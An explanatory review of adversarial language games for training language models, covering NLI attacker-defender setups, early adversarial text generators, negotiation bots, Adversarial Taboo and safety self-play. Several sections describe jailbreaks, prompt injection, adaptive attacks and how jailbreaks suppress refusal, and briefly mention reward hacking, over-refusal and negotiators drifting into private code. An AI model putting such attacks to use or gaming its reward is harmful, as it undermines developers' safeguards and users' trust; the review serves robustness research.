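# Adversarial Language Games as Training for Language Understanding, and Whether They Improve Robustness

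## What is an adversarial language game, and what is claimed for it?

An adversarial language game is a game in natural language between agents with conflicting goals, where one gains when the other makes a mistake. People play such games in debates, cross-examinations and parlour games. In machine learning, the players are language models, programs that generate text one small piece (a "token") at a time, and researchers use the outcome of each round to train one or both of them. Yao, Zhong and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Language Games for Advanced Natural Language Intelligence* that the field had neglected these games, although competition had already produced superhuman programs for board games. They argued that conflict pushes players to reason about each other's intentions and look for new strategies.

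The game has three roles. The attacker writes inputs intended to make the defender fail, and the defender has to respond to them correctly or safely. The judge, which may be a rule, a program or a third model, decides who won the round and so sets the rewards. Some games instead have a challenger that sets questions and a solver that answers them.

An adversarial language game can use natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or is neutral towards it. Suppose the premise is "The committee rejected every proposal but Anna's." The attacker writes the hypothesis "The committee rejected Anna's proposal" and labels it "contradiction". A defender that relies on shared words answers "entailment", because nearly all the words in the hypothesis also appear in the premise. The judge compares the answer with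 the label and gives the attacker +1 and the defender −1. The game is zero-sum because one player's gain always equals the other's loss. After enough such rounds, the defender may learn how "but" changes the meaning of a sentence, and the attacker will then have to find another weakness.

### How a model learns from a round

Most of the training uses two methods, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate example responses by raising the probability it gives to them. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own responses, receives a reward for each, and becomes more likely to produce responses like those that earned higher rewards. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the usual setup for language models, in which the prompt is the situation, the whole response counts as one action, and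 the model receives a single score at the end.

A model that chases a score can wander into strange text that happens to win. Most methods therefore charge it for drifting away from a reference model, normally a frozen copy of itself from before training. In Lambert's notation the model, or "policy", π maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[r] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where r is the reward and the second term, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the old ones. A larger β keeps the model closer to where it began. To get a feel for the size of the charge, take a token to which the reference model gave probability 0.1 and the trained model gives 0.8. The log of the ratio is about 2.1, so with β at 0.1 that token costs roughly 0.2 of reward. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning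 from Human Feedback* explains the purpose of the penalty as the prevention of reward hacking, that is, high scores by means the designer did not want, though that 2026 paper also notes that some recent work leaves it out.

Game training often combines these methods. In *Self-playing Adversarial Language Game Enhances LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2024) first trained their models to imitate the winning side in games that GPT-4 had played. They then applied reinforcement learning to self-play, meaning play against a copy of the same model or against an opponent that is learning at the same time. Both stages included a drift penalty. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) found that training on the game reward alone could worsen open-ended conversation, so they offered the option of mixing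 in supervised fine-tuning on the model's own earlier answers. These additions are sensible, but when a model trained this way improves, the game is only one possible cause.

### The min-max objective, with numbers

Liu and colleagues write the contest as

$$\min_{\pi_A} \max_{\pi_D} \; \mathbb{E}\big[\, r(y_A, y_D) \,\big]$$

Here the attacker π_A produces a prompt y_A, the defender π_D produces a response y_D, and r is the defender's reward, between −1 and 1. The defender tries to maximize the average reward, and the attacker tries to minimize it. Cheng and colleagues put max before min because their R is the attacker's reward; the form is the same apart from the sign.

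A small invented example illustrates the formula. Every hypothesis reuses the words of the premise. The attacker can send reversals, which contradict the premise ("The committee rejected Anna's proposal"), or restatements, which follow from it ("The committee did not reject Anna's proposal"). The defender has two crude habits to choose from. When the words overlap, a suspicious defender tends to answer "contradiction" and a trusting one tends to answer "entailment". Each entry is the defender's average reward, so +0.8 means winning 90% of rounds.

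| Defender's habit | Attacker sends reversals | Attacker sends restatements |
|---|---|---|
| Suspicious | +0.8 | −0.4 |
| Trusting | −0.6 | +0.6 |

A defender trained against an attacker that only sends reversals will settle on suspicion and score +0.8. If the attacker then switches to restatements, the same defender wins three rounds in ten and scores −0.4, because its training never penalized suspicion. A defender that chose between the two habits by tossing a coin would score only 0.1 against reversals (half of 0.8 plus half of −0.6), but it would also score 0.1 against restatements, so the attacker could gain nothing by switching. If the attacker sends reversals five times in twelve, the defender cannot gain by changing its strategy either. Such a pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium, and Liu and colleagues derive a theoretical safety guarantee from one.

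At this equilibrium, the defender mixes two bad habits and earns a reward of 0.1, which means it wins only 55% of rounds. A defender that parsed the word "but" would win in both columns, but the table doesn't include that strategy. Competition penalizes each shallow habit, but experiments are needed to show whether training then leads to comprehension or just a better mix of habits.

When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a defender that never changed, the attacks converged on a few recurring themes, a failure known as mode collapse. This is their main argument for training both sides at once.

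### Neighbouring methods

"Adversarial" has several meanings in language processing. *Deep Adversarial Learning for NLP*, a tutorial by Wang, Singh and Li (2019), distinguished adversarial examples; adversarial training, which adds noise or an adversarial term during optimisation; and adversarial generation, which takes the paired networks that had succeeded with images and adapts them to text. A language game can draw on all three, but it differs from the most similar methods in who writes the inputs and whether the writer learns.

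Word-substitution attacks follow a fixed procedure. In the typical method, described in *Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021), a program takes an existing sentence, finds the words that most affect the model's answer, and replaces them with near-synonyms or misspellings. The program starts each search from scratch and does not get better at attacking. Some algorithms also need thousands of queries to the model, whereas people making the same kind of change needed 10.9 on average, according to *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021).

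Human-written adversarial data comes nearer to a game. In *Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019), paid writers received a passage and a target label and wrote hypotheses until the model got one wrong or they ran out of tries. They earned a bonus for verified successes. The researchers then trained a stronger model on the results and repeated the process, over three rounds. The share of examples that fooled the model and passed checking fell from 18.3% in the first round to 8.1% in the second and 8.6% in the third, where the passages were more varied. But the writers were people, the model changed only between rounds, and each new example took minutes of human time, whereas a model can write attacks for as long as someone pays for the computing.

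Players in a cooperative language game share a goal, such as identifying an object together, so each benefits from being understood. In an adversarial game, such as Yao and colleagues' word game Adversarial Taboo, a player may do better by hiding its goal.

### Why the attacker's example must be valid

This assumes that the attacker's label is right. Suppose the attacker writes "The committee adopted Anna's proposal" and labels it "entailment". The premise leaves open that the committee postponed the matter, so the correct answer is "neutral". A defender that gives this answer loses the round and is trained towards the wrong one. The attacker is rewarded for mislabelling, which encourages it to do so again. A valid adversarial example must both fool the model and have a correct intended answer.

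Invalid examples are common even when the attack starts from a sentence with a known label. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) showed 378 people film and service reviews, some altered by nine word-level attacks. Readers chose a different label from the original for 28.14% of the altered texts. They also disagreed with the official label on about 11% of untouched reviews, so the attacks account for about 17 points. *Adversarial GLUE* found around 90% of automatically generated examples invalid or ambiguous, but its standard was stricter, since at least four of five annotators had to agree on the original label. The wording of the question also matters. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) points out that people may call two sentences "similar" because only a few words differ, even when the meaning has changed.

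The problem can grow when a model invents both the question and the answer. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Questioning the Questions*, examined R-Zero, a system in which a challenger writes mathematics problems for a solver without any outside source of answers. They sampled 200 questions from each round and used a stronger model to check them. The share of valid questions fell from 76.5% in round one to 39.5% in round five. This happens because R-Zero rewards the challenger most when the solver's repeated answers split evenly, which it treats as a sign that the problem is hard but solvable, and answers may split just as evenly when a problem is missing a condition. A filter that kept only questions with middling agreement lowered the valid share in round five to 27.6%. *Program-Verified Self-Evolution for Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a similar decline in the answers, with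 the estimated accuracy of R-Zero's self-generated labels dropping from 79% to 63% during training.

Li and colleagues then tested whether invalid questions harm the solver. They trained one copy on 1,273 questions, 507 of them invalid, and another on the same set with the invalid questions repaired. The model averaged 46.17 on seven mathematics benchmarks before training, 46.54 after training on the original set, and 49.91 after training on the repaired one. Nearly all the benefit of training disappeared when two in five questions were invalid. The repairs came from a much stronger model, which may have improved the questions in other ways too, but the direction of the effect is clear enough.

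A similar problem arises in safety games when the attacker rewrites a harmful request so heavily that nothing harmful remains. If the judge still counts the request as harmful, the defender learns to refuse harmless requests (over-refusal). Partly to prevent this, Liu and colleagues reward their attacker for preserving the intent of the original request, whether harmful or benign.

### Three claims

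Researchers make three claims for these games, and they often travel together.

The first claim is that playing improves general language ability. Yao and colleagues expected the skills of their game to carry over to tasks such as search and customer service. Cheng and colleagues reported gains on a broad range of reasoning benchmarks for two open models whose training included self-play at the word game.

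The second claim is that the defender becomes robust to the opponent it trained against. OpenAI has used this approach in commercial models. Its *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes an attacker that generated training material for GPT-5.6. After this training, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 0.05% of that attacker's direct prompt injections.

The third claim, which matters most to anyone deploying a model, is that the games improve robustness to unseen attacks, meaning attacks of a kind or from a source that was not in training. Liu and colleagues report safety improvements of up to 95% across 14 benchmarks. OpenAI reports that a newer model failed one-sixth as often on the company's hardest direct-injection benchmark as its best production model from four months earlier, though successive commercial models differ in more than their adversarial training.

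The suspicious defender in the payoff table satisfies the second claim but not the third, so the third does not follow from the second. The first claim does not follow from either of the others.

"Unseen" itself admits of degrees:

1. New samples from the same attacker. The wording is fresh and the strategies are familiar.
2. New task domains. Nie and colleagues moved from encyclopedia passages to news, fiction and transcripts of speech in their third round; OpenAI computes its attack success rates on scenarios held out of training.
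3. A different attacker. Nie and colleagues reserved some writers for the test set alone. One of their strongest models scored 53.7% on the whole test set and 49.7% on the reserved writers' examples, although everyone followed the same instructions.
4. Human attackers, whom Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, treat as a necessary test in addition to automated ones.
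5. An adaptive attack, that is, one designed or optimised against the particular defender under test.

The order is rough, since a hurried person may be a weaker opponent than a patient program, but the last step is still a large one. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared fixed injection templates with attacks that adapt to the defender's observed behaviour. Some defences that let through few of the fixed templates failed against up to 50% of the adaptive attacks.

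"Attack success rate" can mean the share of single attempts that succeed or the share of cases in which the attacker succeeds at least once. If one attempt in ten succeeds and attempts are independent, an attacker with ten tries per case succeeds at least once in about 65% of cases.

### What safety games test

Much of the recent work trains defenders against jailbreaks and prompt injections. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get the model to act against its developer's intent. In a prompt injection, an attacker places text in the model's input, for example in an email or web page it reads during a task, to try to make it follow instructions that its developer or user did not authorise.

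A model can fail in these games even when it understands the request. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* found two distinct directions in models' internal activity, one that tracks whether a request is harmful and one that triggers refusal. Certain jailbreaks weakened the refusal direction but not the harmfulness direction, so the model complied with requests it still internally classed as harmful. *HARC* (2026) reports a similar separation across five model families. Training could therefore lower the attack success rate by tying refusal more firmly to the model's existing recognition of harm, without improving its understanding of language.

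Success doesn't necessarily show understanding either, because a defender that refuses everything never complies with a harmful request. Liu and colleagues therefore include benign requests that look suspicious, and let the attacker win when the defender refuses one. The defender then has to understand requests well enough to tell a dangerous one from a harmless one in similar words. Injections require similar comprehension when the defender must also finish its original task, because it has to work out which instructions belong to the user's request and which came with the material it was asked to read.

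## How did researchers first train text generators against language-understanding models?

Researchers were training text models against each other well before there were chatbots to attack. Between 2017 and 2022, they trained small networks that wrote or altered text alongside networks that had to classify it, find the altered words or bargain with the writer. The idea came from generative adversarial networks (GANs), a 2014 method for images in which a generator produces pictures and a discriminator classifies images as real or generated. It caught on quickly, and when Wang and colleagues searched the field's main archive for their tutorial, they found more than 20 times as many papers mentioning "adversarial" in 2018 as in 2016. Large language models have since replaced nearly all of these systems, but some features of current games, such as the drift penalty, address problems that researchers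 first encountered in these experiments.

### Why text blocks the gradient

Training software calculates a neural network's gradients, which measure how a tiny change in each parameter would change the error, and uses them to adjust the parameters. In an image GAN, it calculates the generator's gradients by working backward from the discriminator's error through the pixels. This works because a pixel's brightness can change slightly, which slightly changes the discriminator's output.

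Words are discrete, so a small change to a generator's probabilities usually doesn't change the word it samples. Suppose a generator completes "A man is driving the ..." with "car" at probability 0.6 and "truck" at 0.4, and samples "car". If training raises "truck" to 0.41, the classifier will almost always still receive "car" and make the same error, so the change appears to have had no effect. The average error over all possible outputs does change smoothly, but computing it exactly would require running the classifier on every possible sentence, and a vocabulary of 30,000 words allows about 6 × 10⁴⁴ ten-word sequences.

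The usual way round this is a reinforcement learning method called REINFORCE, which rests on the identity

$$\nabla_\phi\, \mathbb{E}[R(x)] = \mathbb{E}\big[(R(x) - b)\, \nabla_\phi \log p_\phi(x)\big]$$

Here φ stands for the generator's parameters, x is a sampled text, R(x) is its reward (the classifier's error, for instance) and b is a baseline such as the average reward. Training makes texts that score above the baseline more likely and those below it less likely, without passing any gradient through the words. The method is noisy because a ten-word sentence typically gets a single score, which doesn't show how much each word contributed.

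### AdvEntuRe's rules and generators

Kang, Khot and colleagues (2018) applied the GAN idea to natural language inference in *ADVENTURE*. They began with a classifier that did well on standard tests but badly on some very easy sentences. It predicted that "The dog did not eat all of the chickens" entails "The dog ate all of the chickens". It also predicted, with a score of 92%, that if the red box is in the blue box, then the blue box is in the red one. The researchers attributed much of this to the training data. SNLI, a set of 570,000 pairs written by crowd workers, is repetitive, and only about 2% of its test pairs contain a negation word. Their other dataset, SciTail, has 27,000 pairs and two labels, entailment and neutral.

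Their system, AdvEntuRe, has two kinds of attacker. The first is a set of fixed rules, each of which pairs a change to a sentence with a label for the result:

- WordNet, a database of word relations, supplies synonyms and broader terms ("car" becomes "vehicle", label: entailment) and antonyms (label: contradiction).
- PPDB, a paraphrase database, supplies 24,273 word-level paraphrases, all labelled entailment.
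- SICK, an older inference dataset, supplies 12,508 replacement patterns, each with its own label.
- One hand-written rule inserts "not" or "did not" (label: contradiction).

A sentence and its altered copy differ by a word or so, which makes for an easy question. To get harder ones, Kang and colleagues chained each alteration to an original pair. "A man is playing soccer" entails "A man is playing a game". A rule turns the second sentence into "A person is playing a game", which it entails, so the soccer sentence must entail the new one as well. The label for the chained pair comes from a lookup table:

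| Premise to original hypothesis | Alteration: entailment | Alteration: contradiction | Alteration: neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | entailment | contradiction | neutral |
| Contradiction | undefined | undefined | neutral |
| Neutral | neutral | neutral | neutral |

A second table covers altered premises, where most combinations come out undefined or neutral.

These labels are approximate. For example, the premise "A dog is running in the park" and the hypothesis "A poodle is running in the park" have the label neutral. Replacing "poodle" with the broader term "dog" makes the hypothesis identical to the premise, so the correct label is entailment, but the table gives neutral. The rules also ignore context. One rule changed a dirt bike rider who "catches some air" to one who "catches some atmosphere", with the label entailment. AdvEntuRe's classifier therefore trains on some invalid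 examples.

The second kind of attacker is a trainable sequence-to-sequence model, a network that reads one sentence and writes another. Each label has its own generator. The "contradiction" generator, for example, learns from the contradicting pairs in the training data to write a contradicting hypothesis for any premise. The system assumes that each new sentence fits its generator's label, which was sometimes wrong. For a premise about a rider jumping over an aeroplane, the neutral generator produced "a person is in a blue dog is in a park".

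The full training procedure runs as follows:

1. Train the classifier and the neural generators separately on the original data.
2. Take a small batch of original pairs and apply the rules and the generators to it.
3. Keep a random subset of the new pairs, with the same mix of labels as the batch. (For SNLI the limit is one new pair per original, for SciTail one per two.)
4. Update the classifier on the original and new pairs together.
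5. Update the neural generators, using the classifier's error as the signal: the larger the error, the better for them.
6. Go on to the next batch, and make 30 passes of this kind in all.

The subset is necessary because the lexical rules alone could apply in more than 17 million ways. Drawing a new subset for every batch keeps the classifier from memorising a few word pairs. Step 5 is crude because it uses one error figure for the whole batch, so a generator gets the same credit for its easiest sentence as for its hardest. The rules themselves are not trained.

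### The rules did most of the work

Kang and colleagues report three main gains: 4.7 points of accuracy on SciTail, 2.8 points on SNLI when the classifier saw only 1% of the training data, and 6.1 points on SNLI test pairs containing negation. All three came from the fixed rules, without any adversarial updates. Only the last row below reports a result from the full loop.

| Test accuracy (%) | SNLI, 1% of data | SNLI, all data | SciTail, 1% of data | SciTail, all data |
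|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 57.68 | 84.52 | 56.60 | 74.29 |
| With rules | 60.45 | 84.40 | 61.74 | 79.03 |
| With fixed neural generators | 58.35 | 84.68 | 65.78 | 76.92 |
| With both, trained adversarially | 59.33 | 83.25 | 63.28 | 78.60 |

The researchers tested eight combinations of dataset and sample size. The adversarial loop scored highest in one of them, with half of the SciTail data, where it led by 0.09 points. On the full SNLI dataset, it did worse than the classifier alone.

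This doesn't prove that the competition did harm, because nobody tested rules and neural generators together with both held fixed. Mixing sources may itself lower accuracy. On a tenth of SciTail, the negation rule alone brought accuracy to 69.05%, while all the rule sources together reached only 64.16%. The paper credits the GAN framework for one good result, the 70.77% that the neural generators achieved on the same tenth of SciTail, but its main results list the same figure for generators that stayed fixed.

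The neural generators helped most when data was scarcest, adding 9.2 points when the classifier trained on 235 SciTail pairs. Kang and colleagues suspect that a generator trained on so little data produces noisy sentences, and that the noise keeps the classifier from overfitting. With plenty of data, the generator tends to copy sentences the classifier has already seen. If they are right, varied training sentences could produce the gain without adversarial training.

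The classifier trained on a tenth of SciTail seems to have relied on shared words. This is a real weakness, because a negated sentence shares nearly all its words with the original but doesn't follow from it, and the negation rule addressed it. The 6.1-point gain on SNLI is harder to interpret. The test had 201 pairs, so the gain amounts to about a dozen more correct answers. Of those pairs, 108 were labeled "contradiction", the same label the rule gives to a sentence and its negation, so a classifier that merely leaned towards "contradiction" on seeing "not" would have gained some of those points. The people who wrote the test questions were not trying to fool this classifier, so the results measure accuracy and provide little evidence about resistance to an attacker.

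### ELECTRA and its abandoned adversary

*ELECTRA* (Clark, Luong and colleagues, 2020) uses a generator earlier, during pretraining, when a model learns about language in general before it learns any particular task. The standard method at the time, BERT, hid 15% of the words in a text and trained a model to fill the gaps. ELECTRA instead has a small generator fill the gaps, and trains the main model, the discriminator, to decide whether each word is original or a replacement. For example, if the generator changed "rejected" to "accepted" in "The committee rejected every proposal", the discriminator would need the surrounding text to detect the change. Researchers discard the generator after pretraining.

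The method was efficient because the discriminator learns from every word in the text instead of only the hidden 15%. With the same amount of computing, ELECTRA scored 85.1 on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, compared with 82.2 for BERT.

It looks like a GAN, and Clark and colleagues took care to explain that it isn't one. The training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MLM}}(\theta_G) + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{Disc}}(\theta_D)$$

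where the first term is the generator's error at guessing the hidden words and the second is the discriminator's error at spotting replacements. The generator learns by maximum likelihood, meaning that it raises the probability of the word that was really there. It gains nothing when the discriminator errs, so there is no game.

Clark and colleagues also trained an adversarial version of ELECTRA, using REINFORCE to train the generator to maximise the discriminator's error. To make the problem more tractable, they scored each replaced word separately, as if the discriminator's prediction for it did not depend on the other replacements. The resulting model still beat BERT but did worse than ordinary ELECTRA, which they attributed to two problems. First, the adversarial generator predicted the hidden word correctly only 58% of the time, against 65% for one trained by maximum likelihood, mainly,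 they thought, because reinforcement learning is inefficient when there are so many possible words to try. Second, it put most of its probability on a single word at each gap, which resembled mode collapse and gave the discriminator little variety to learn from.

Still, 58 per cent is respectable for a generator that never received the correct words during training. It apparently learned a fair amount about which words fit by learning to fool the language-understanding model.

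Two further results suggest that the difficulty of the replacements matters more than any conflict between the two models. Generators between a quarter and half the size of the discriminator worked best, and larger ones made the discriminator worse. When Clark and colleagues finished training the generator before starting a discriminator from scratch, the discriminator sometimes learned only to give the most common answer. Training both together gave the discriminator easy replacements early on and harder ones later.

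### AMOS gives the adversary less to do

Two years later, Meng, Xiong and colleagues (2022), in *Pretraining Text Encoders with Adversarial Mixture of Training Signal Generators*, found a place for an adversary in this scheme by restricting what it could control. Their system, AMOS, has one generator that makes predictions at three depths: after its fourth, sixth and eighth layers. The shallow predictions contain blunders in grammar, and the deeper ones are mostly plausible. All three learn by maximum likelihood, as in ELECTRA. The adversarial part sets only the weights with which AMOS blends the three at each gap, and it learns to choose the blend that most confuses the discriminator. The generator's side of the training now minimises

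$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GEN}} - \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{DISC}}$$

and the minus sign brings the conflict back, although its gradient reaches only the blending.

Meng and colleagues used Gumbel-Softmax instead of REINFORCE to pass a gradient through the sampling step. For this calculation, Gumbel-Softmax replaces the sampled word with a weighted mixture of words. It adds random noise to the log-probabilities, then uses a "temperature" to sharpen the distribution. At their temperature of 0.3, and leaving out the noise, probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 become weights of roughly 0.79 and 0.21. The mixture is then close to a definite choice, but its weights can still change by small amounts.

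AMOS averaged 88.6 on GLUE, against 85.5 for ELECTRA at a similar size. Very little of this gain came from the adversary. When Meng and colleagues removed the adversarial training and blended the three predictions equally, accuracy fell by 0.2 points on MNLI, a large inference test, and scores fell by 0.3 to 0.4 points on SQuAD 2.0, a reading test. Repeated fine-tuning runs from the same pretrained model varied by 0.1 to 0.3 points, and pretraining was too expensive to repeat, so the effect may be real but is small. In their code, a model trained with a single six-layer generator and no adversary scored 88.6 on MNLI, compared with 86.9 for ELECTRA and 88.9 for full AMOS. Most of the improvement over ELECTRA on that test therefore came from other changes to the model and its training.

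The timing of the difficulty also seems to matter. During training, the adversary gradually moved weight towards the deepest predictions. When Meng and colleagues used the adversary's final weights from the start, MNLI accuracy was lower than with equal weights. They also tried letting the adversarial gradient change the generator's word predictions, as Clark and colleagues had done by other means. Training was unstable until they shrank that gradient to about a tenth, and then it made hardly any difference.

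### Negotiators that drift from English

Bargaining is a partly cooperative adversarial game, since both sides lose if they fail to agree. *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017) introduced a task in which two players exchange messages to divide a few books, hats and balls. Each player has private values for the items, which add up to 10, and both score zero if they reach no deal or report different ones. Lewis and colleagues collected 5,808 dialogues between people and trained a model to imitate them. The model wrote fluently but gave in too easily, so they used REINFORCE to train it further in negotiations against a copy of itself, with its own score as the reward.

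When Lewis and colleagues updated both copies, the pair drifted away from human language. This is unsurprising because the reward depends only on how the books and hats are divided, so any code will do as long as the other copy understands it. To limit the drift, the researchers froze one copy, so that the learner always negotiated with a partner whose language resembled the human data. They also made one update on real human dialogues after every four reinforcement updates. Some drift remained, and perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts what people wrote, rose from 5.47 to 5.86.

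The skill that the negotiator gained by training against a frozen partner did not carry over to people, even friendly ones. Against the frozen partner, it averaged 7.1 points to its opponent's 4.2. Against people it averaged 4.3, lower than the 4.7 of the model that had only imitated humans. It did slightly better in the deals it closed (6.4 against 6.2), but it closed fewer of them, 67% instead of 77%. A stronger variant, which also simulated the rest of the conversation before each message, reached agreement with people only 57% of the time. These negotiators often just rephrased the same demand. The frozen copy tended to give in, but people would rather walk away with nothing.

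### Attacking the negotiators, then retraining them

In *Evaluating and Enhancing the Robustness of Dialogue Systems*, Cheng, Wei and Hsieh (2019) built opponents to exploit these negotiators. They defined robustness as performance against the worst feasible opponent. Their attackers maximised the "advantage", the attacker's score minus the target's, which ranges from −10 to 10. One attacker was trained by reinforcement learning, using only the outcomes of its games. Others used the target's parameters to find small edits to a sentence that would lead the target into a bad decision.

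The researchers also changed the rules so that the target stated which items it would take and the attacker automatically got the rest, which meant every negotiation ended in a deal. In one dialogue the attacker wrote "take book you get rest", and the target agreed, claimed only the book and lost by 9 points to 2. Under the original rules, both sides would have scored zero if they had understood the deal differently. The attacker's message was also so garbled that a person might have asked who was supposed to get the book. Some of the attacker's measured advantage may therefore come from ambiguous language and lenient scoring.

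To defend the target, Cheng, Wei and Hsieh alternated between training it against the learned attacker and training the attacker against the updated target. They then tested the retrained target against all the attacks, including several it had not been trained against.

| Opponent | Advantage before retraining | Advantage after |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary negotiator, no attack | 0.05 | −0.13 |
| Learned attacker (used in retraining) | 2.32 | −1.80 |
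| Edited message that draws out a lower demand | 0.77 | −1.77 |
| Edited message that ends the talks at once | 4.95 | 4.52 |
| Combined attack that picks its moment | 5.78 | 3.98 |

The retrained target clearly succeeded in defending against the opponent used in training. It also reached agreement with a normal negotiator more often, in 92% of negotiations rather than 76%, and its own score rose. Against unseen attacks, it defended well against one kind of edited message but poorly against the other. Attackers using that second kind still came out ahead in 81% of negotiations, down from 90%. The attacks that remained dangerous were adaptive, meaning they could search the retrained target's own parameters for a weakness.

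Cheng, Wei and Hsieh suggest that the retrained model detects slightly unnatural sentences and so may have better reading comprehension. They also observed that it had become harder to find a sentence that ends the conversation quickly. A model that had only learned to be slower to say "deal" would produce that result without any better comprehension, and they ran no test that could distinguish the two explanations.

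### What replaced these methods

Researchers replaced the small generators first. A sequence-to-sequence model trained on a few thousand pairs had to learn English and learn to attack at the same time, from a noisy reward. An attacker built on a large language model already writes fluently, so most of its samples are at least sensible attempts, and rewarding the better ones gives a useful training signal. Because words are still discrete, today's games still rely on reinforcement learning. The drift penalty serves the same purpose as Lewis and colleagues' regular return to human dialogues. For natural language inference, researchers also turned to adversarial examples written by people, as in *Adversarial NLI*.

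Some negotiation researchers responded to drift by taking the choice of words out of the game. *Let's Negotiate! A Survey of Negotiation Dialogue Systems* (2024) lists work that separates strategy from wording, so that one component can optimise decisions such as what price to propose while another, trained on human dialogue, phrases the message. As in AMOS, the competitive component has only a few choices to make. The survey also lists a later method in which language models negotiate with each other and learn "in context" from another model's feedback. The feedback goes into the prompt for the next round and the parameters don't change, so there is no gradient to block.

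## How is Adversarial Taboo played, and what did its first experiments show?

Lewis and colleagues' negotiators could drift away from English because their scores depended only on who got the books and hats. In Adversarial Taboo, the result depends instead on whether a player says a particular word. Yao and colleagues posted the game in 2019 and published it at the AAAI conference in 2021.

The game takes its name from a cooperative party game in which one player describes a word, without using certain forbidden words, so that a partner can guess it. Yao and colleagues point out that this version allows a shortcut. A player whose word is "memory" can just ask "Long short-term what?", prompting the partner to complete the name of a well-known type of neural network. In the adversarial version, the same clue would let the opponent guess the word and win. Even so, in *Don't Say It!* (2026),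 two open-weight models playing the cooperative game in Italian guessed considerably worse than people did.

### The rules

1. The judge gives the attacker a target word, which the defender can't see.
2. The attacker speaks first. In each turn, both players say a sentence, and the attacker tries to steer the conversation so that the defender says the target word.
3. The judge checks that each sentence is fluent and relevant to the conversation.
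4. If the defender says the target word or a variant of it, such as the plural, the attacker wins.
5. The defender may guess the word once, at any point. A correct guess wins the game. After a wrong one, play continues and the defender has no guess left.
6. At the turn limit (ten in the experiments), a defender that has not yet guessed must do so. If it is wrong, or has already used its guess, the game is a tie.

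Cheng and colleagues later used a modified version of the game for self-play training, in which a wrong guess loses the game at once.

Suppose the target word is "candle". The attacker opens by saying the power went out for three hours last night. The defender sympathises and asks whether there was a torch in the house. The attacker answers that the batteries were flat, and a torch would have looked odd on the dinner table anyway.

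If the defender now says, "You should keep some candles in a drawer," the attacker wins. But both of the attacker's remarks were about doing without electric light, and a defender that notices this can guess "candle" and win instead. Guessing too early is risky, because a defender that guessed "blackout" after the first remark could then only avoid losing by speaking carefully for the other nine turns. A defender could also play safe with replies like "Eat earlier next time", which avoid the word but don't help it work out what the word is.

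Yao and colleagues list four abilities that the game requires. The attacker must hide its intention and induce the defender to say the word. These aims conflict, because a stronger hint makes the defender more likely both to say the word by accident and to guess it correctly. The defender must infer the attacker's intention and avoid the word while giving relevant replies. The researchers class these abilities as pragmatics, which concerns what people mean and want in a particular context, beyond grammar and literal meaning. Players also need general knowledge, such as knowing that people put candles on dinner tables.

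### Four stages of questions and answers

The first experiments used a simplified game in which the attacker only asked questions and the defender only answered them. The attacker was a program that turned Wikipedia sentences into questions. The defender retrieved the three most relevant Wikipedia paragraphs and picked out a few words as its answer, using one of two reading models, DocQA or a model based on BERT. Yao and colleagues chose 563 common, concrete nouns as targets and played five games with each, which makes 2,815 games for every pairing of strategies. They improved the two sides in turn:

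- **Stage 1.** The attacker asks directly about the target word (for "candle", it might ask what is made of wax and has a wick). The defender answers as well as it can and never guesses.
- **Stage 2.** The defender starts to guess. Its reading model scores each word as a possible start or end of the answer, and the defender calculates its confidence in an answer a as

$$\mathrm{conf}(a) = \exp\big(S_{\text{start}}(a) + S_{\text{end}}(a)\big)$$

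When this exceeds a fixed threshold (1,000 for DocQA, 10 for the BERT model), the defender guesses the answer instead of saying it. In Stage 3, the attacker hides its aim by also asking about related things, which it finds in ConceptNet, a database of common-sense relations. At each turn, it has a 60% chance of moving to the target word itself. In Stage 4, the defender stops giving its most likely answer and says its second choice instead, if it is confident enough in that choice and the choice doesn't contain the first. It also adds up its confidence in each top answer over several turns before it guesses.

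| Stage | Attacker wins (DocQA) | Defender wins (DocQA) | Ties (DocQA) | Average turns (DocQA) | Attacker wins (BERT) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Direct questions, no defence | 99.5% | – | 0.5% | 1.94 | 99.3% |
| 2. Direct questions, defender guesses | 39.7% | 59.9% | 0.4% | 1.91 | 43.9% |
| 3. Indirect questions, defender guesses | 70.8% | 26.1% | 3.1% | 3.64 | 70.7% |
| 4. Indirect questions, defender guesses and avoids | 55.7% | 28.5% | 15.8% | 4.87 | 58.8% |

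The attacker's near-perfect score in the first stage mostly confirms that the question-answering system worked, because the correct answer to each question was the target word and nothing led the defender to withhold it.

The attacker probably recovers in the third stage in large part because the defender gets only one guess. A question about a related concept can lead the defender to make a confident but wrong guess, after which it can only keep answering. In the researchers' example, where the target is "bicycle", the defender guesses "bus" and soon after suggests bicycles.

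In the fourth stage, the attacker's share of wins fell by 15.1 points, while the defender's rose by only 2.4 and the share of ties rose by 12.7. The defender had become better at avoiding the target word but hardly any better at guessing it. It avoided the word by deliberately giving the answer its model ranked second, with only a confidence threshold to keep the answer sensible. A customer-service system that did the same would be harder to trick but less useful.

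### Who did the adapting?

Yao and colleagues present these alternating rises as an example of skills that could emerge when two players adapt to each other. In the experiment, however, the researchers set the thresholds by hand and wrote each new strategy themselves to exploit or repair a weakness in the last one. Winning or losing a game never changed a player's parameters. The four stages illustrate what co-adaptation might look like, but they don't show that a model would discover indirect questions or cautious answers by playing.

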